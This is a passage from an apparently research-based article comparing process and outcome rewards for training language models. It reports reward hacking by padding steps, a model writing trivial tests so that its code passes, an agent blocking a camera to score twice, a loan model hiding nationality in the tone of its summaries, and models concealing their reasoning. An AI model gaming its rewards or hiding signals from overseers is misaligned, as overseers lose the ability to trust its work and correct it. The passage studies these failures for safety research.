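| VeriGate's step credit, all groups | 21.7 |
| VeriGate, each step credited only with its own score | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting when the PRM counts made the largest difference, raising the score from 10.0 to 26.7 with the product reward and from 21.7 to 27.8 with step credit. With that restriction, dividing the credit among steps scored only 1.1 points higher than the product reward. VeriGate beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, by 1.2 points.

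The paper's abstract reports average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 over GRPO. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model went from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more problem out of thirty.

VeriGate's credit also has a familiar weakness, which is that repeating a step raises the credit of every step before it, because c is a sum of positive scores. For example, a group might contain two failed attempts, one with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the other with 0.6 and 0.2.

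| | Opening step of the first attempt | Opening step of the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| As written | +1.71 | +0.07 |
| Second attempt repeats its opening step four more times | +0.36 | +1.76 |

The repetition reverses the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if an exploit raises or rescales every value of c in a group in the same way. This result covers a stock phrase that inflates all attempts equally, but not padding that appears in only some of them. They also found that wrong solutions with high PRM scores tended to have more words and steps than those with low scores.

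The answer check can counteract padding only in groups that contain a success. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and after one pass of GRPO it still did so on 39.9%. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%. The PRM's scores would therefore determine most of the updates on DAPO-MATH, and Agrawal and colleagues show that these scores match correctness much less well on hard problems than on easier ones. The PRM also adds computation, since it has 7 billion parameters and has to score every step in the groups without a success.

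Even so, imperfect scores can be better than no signal. A separate experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems that the model had failed in every attempt after a pass of GRPO. Further training that rewarded only correct answers gave an average accuracy of 14.9% on the six benchmarks. Training with VeriGate gave 24.7%, and training with the product of PRM scores gave 23.4% despite clear signs of reward hacking.

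Outcomes can also set the direction of each update while step scores set only its size. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) leaves the reward for each attempt unchanged and uses step scores to weight the steps in the loss, roughly

update for a step = weight of the step × advantage of the attempt

With positive weights, no step of a below-average attempt can receive positive credit. Two runs continued from the same checkpoint, one with step weights and one without. The weights raised the share of correct repairs from 48.0% to 53.0% and shortened the attempts. But weights can't restore a signal when every attempt in a group has the same reward. The method therefore depends on a graded outcome reward to distinguish between failed attempts, and the paper uses one with several layers.

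### Updating the scorer during training

All of these methods keep the scorer fixed while the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the alternative of updating both together, so that the scorer learns from the solutions the policy currently writes. If the scorer overrates a phrase that was too rare to appear in its original training data, that phrase would soon be common in the new data.

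Tsao and colleagues' 2026 robot method keeps retraining the classifier that compares successes with failures. Suppose a useless action occurs at some point in 10% of both successful and failed episodes, so its score is log(0.10 / 0.10) = 0. If the policy begins to overuse the action and runs out of time as a result, it might occur in 20% of successes and 60% of failures. After the classifier is retrained, the action's score would be log(0.20 / 0.60) = −1.10 and training would discourage it, whereas a fixed scorer would still give it 0.

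The correction works only if the exploit causes failures. If the same action became equally common in successes, its score would return to 0, so the method would not penalize padding that leaves the answer right. The method also needs some successes to compare with.

For language models, the main obstacle is getting new labels. If a trainer relabels 1,000 solutions by cutting each in six places and sampling eight completions per cut, each refresh takes 48,000 completions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PRIME, a method from 2025, derives implicit step rewards from the policy's own attempts and their outcomes. Ordinary training already produces both, so the scorer can learn from each new batch without separate step labels.

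The survey warns that an updated scorer and the policy may converge on a new, less visible form of reward hacking. It also reports that rewards generated entirely by the model itself often fail to produce a reliable judge. Fresh labels help only if they come from something the policy can't influence, such as people or an answer check. The held-out tasks used for monitoring should also stay out of the scorer's training data. Otherwise, the scorer could learn to score those tasks accurately while still overrating wrong solutions elsewhere.

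## When is judging steps safer than judging outcomes?

VeriGate and *Posterior-GRPO* guard against flawed step scores by letting the final result override them. That protection depends on how well the trainer can measure the result. An answer check can pass a solution whose reasoning is wrong, and an agent can fake the evidence a check relies on. Some decisions have consequences that appear only years after training ends. In these cases, someone who can tell whether a step is sensible may have better information than any outcome score.

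### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In one word problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. One model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The answer is right, so an outcome reward would reinforce the whole solution, including the false statement about days.

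Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the outcome version, the model was given five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions with the right final answer and repeated the cycle up to five times. In the process version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, so "process feedback" here meant demonstrations rather than scores.

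At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. For each system, human raters then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer. The table shows error rates (%). The lower bracketed figure in the last column counts only solutions that both raters faulted, and the higher one counts those that either faulted.

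| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
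| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of training differ by only about one point in final-answer accuracy. But out of 100 problems, the model trained on final answers would give about 15 right answers with faulty reasoning, compared with about 9 for the model trained on human solutions, and checking only the answers would catch none of these. The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed, but the model trained on final answers did worse under either way of counting.

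The last row complicates the case for step labels. That system learned from a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its reasoning was almost as good as that of the systems trained on human solutions. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that this result may be particular to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

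They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. Outcome feedback needed only one to four tokens of labels per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

### The argument for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun explain why their organisation, Ought, chose to build systems from steps that people can understand and judge. They argue that outcome data are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to collect for tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Developers can't wait thirty years to reward a forecast, but a person can judge whether a review of the evidence asked a clear question, found the relevant studies and discarded the unreliable ones. If developers can divide a long task into short ones that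 make sense on their own, people can demonstrate or judge each part.

This premise holds only if people can find such a division and know what a good step looks like. Uesato and colleagues give chip design as a case where outcomes are easier to judge than steps. A program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, while judging individual design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge. Small errors also add up over many steps, and nobody finds out which reviews failed if the outcome isn't checked.

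The next premise is that a sufficiently capable system will exploit any imperfect measure of the outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that long-term goals have to be replaced by measures that do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. If corrupting a sensor is easier than doing the job, a strong optimiser will eventually corrupt the sensor. Judging each step on its merits would remove the reward for corrupting the sensor, if the judge understands the step. People can misjudge steps too, so the premise supports process supervision only where steps are harder to fake than results.

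Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that researchers should develop process supervision before advanced systems made it urgent, because it was still undecided whether process supervision or end-to-end training would prevail. Developers can almost always improve a chosen metric by training a whole system on it end to end, but the system's parts then lose their separate meanings. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this change to be hard to reverse. They think that systems built from understandable steps could also last, by rejecting any modification that made a part's role less clear.

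A published reply to the essay raises the question of why anyone would build in such a rule when the pressure is to improve the final metric. It suggests that reusable parts could give modular systems a more practical advantage. For instance, a robot arm could use a general vision network whose training costs are spread over many products. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves concede that end-to-end training had already displaced more structured systems in vision and language. DeepSeek's later success in training R1-Zero with outcome rewards fits that pattern. These doubts are about which approach the industry will adopt, not which reward is safer for a given task.

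A system may also be hard to understand even when each of its parts is easy to understand. A program with thousands of readable lines can still fail in ways nobody predicted, and improving the outcome measure might be a better use of limited human attention.

### Crediting a step without its consequences

Adding step scores does not by itself remove the incentive to fake a result. If the trainer credits each step with all the rewards that follow, a step that prepares a fake success still receives credit for that success. Potential-based shaping has the same problem, because it is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the measured reward, even if that policy cheats.

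Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, therefore cut the link between a step and later rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Leaving out discounting, the two credit rules are

ordinary training: reward for this step + all later rewards

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is a forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. A person, a handwritten rule or a model can provide it, but it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The policy can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve steps that will only be useful later. But training does not reward a plan for benefits the overseer does not foresee.

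This is own-score credit, used for a different purpose. It does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, which is an advantage when the measured outcome rewards cheating, because the designer then wants the best policy to change.

MONA can be as effective as ordinary training when its approval accurately forecasts future return. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the return the best policy would go on to earn. If the approval instead equals the return an expert would go on to earn, the learned policy is at least as good as the expert's, so MONA can do better than imitation.

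### The blocked camera

The clearest numbers come from a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, which the designers do not want.

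Doing the task properly earns at most 0.99. Blocking the camera earns at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, even if it takes all 50 moves, so an agent trained on the total reward should learn to block the camera. The designers' intended reward, which the agent does not see, subtracts 1 for the second box, cancelling the reward for the first.

For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that does the task as intended. Suppose the intended route needs six more moves. A move along it leaves five, so its credit is −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A move that starts pushing a box towards the camera might leave seven, for a credit of −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. Neither sum includes the reward for the second box, which would arrive much later, so the agent keeps to the intended route.

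Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that the original team released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent gains from cheating, rather than only keeping it from discovering how to cheat. The agent became more likely to block the camera when they let it take account of rewards further ahead. If blocking required more boxes, though, the agent could look further ahead without learning to cheat.

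The ideal approval makes this a favourable test, because the researchers already knew the right behaviour. Another of their experiments used much weaker approval. A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was rewarded for passing them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model wrote a program that sorted the list. Under either method, the judge would have given full marks to ten copies of a correct test. But under MONA, the model got no extra credit for writing tests that its program could pass more easily later.

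### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also show why estimating a step's value from sampled completions is unsafe when the result can mislead. In their loan experiment, a model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A right decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. By design, nationality predicts the right decision every time and finances predict it 70% of the time, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

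With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, it reached about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions. The researchers then replaced the approval with the reward that a frozen model earned when it made the decision from the same summary. The policy learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

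A prover's progress score has the same weakness, because a step that sets up a fake success raises the prover's measured chance of success. The score works for mathematics because it is hard to pass the answer check with a wrong answer. Using a better forecaster can also reintroduce the problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and their forecast would then reinforce the signal.

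Heath tested whether approval can be learned from examples. In Camera Dropbox, one classifier predicted whether a move belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best reported run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show that learned approval is safe.

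MONA also does not prevent cheating that pays off within one step. In the programming experiment, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also warn that a model may pursue reward hacks that its training did not encourage, a concern they take from Ngo (2020). *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* likewise describes an earlier form of the idea as not intended to be a complete solution to safety. Rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can teach it to hide the reasoning behind its misbehaviour.

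### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have given it a low score, but ordinary training could discover it because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

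The same trade-off appears on the five-place map. Suppose the move from A to G sometimes fails, which makes the route through A worth 0.63. The overseer does not know that C leads anywhere, so moves to C get no approval. An agent trained with MONA goes through A, while one trained on outcomes goes through C, for a measured value of 0.9. If the route through C reaches G, the MONA agent earns 0.27 less than it could have. If the outcome-trained agent has instead found a way to trigger the goal sensor from C, it never does the task.

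Let p be the probability that the surprising route is genuine. Outcome training is then worth 0.9p on average, so it beats 0.63 only if p is above 0.7. If a fake success is worth −1 instead of 0, p has to be above about 0.86. The case for accepting MONA's loss of performance is stronger when the designer trusts the outcome measure less or a disguised failure would do more harm. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered that loss unnecessary for most systems then in use and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

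### Which measure is easier to fake?

A designer can compare step and outcome rewards by trying to satisfy each one without doing the task. On a competition problem with a known answer, a policy can do little to pass the answer check except find or guess the answer, but a process reward model (PRM) has given full marks to a single harmless sentence. The outcome reward is therefore safer for such problems, unless the reasoning itself has to be right, as in teaching.

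When an agent writes the tests for its own program, it can easily fake a passing result, but a reviewer who checks whether the tests cover the problem is harder to fool. For a thirty-year forecast, no outcome is available during training, so the designer has to ask whether the policy could write a convincing argument more easily than a sound one. A stronger policy may find ways to fake a measure that a weaker one could not, so the designer has to keep checking how easily steps and outcomes can be faked as training proceeds.
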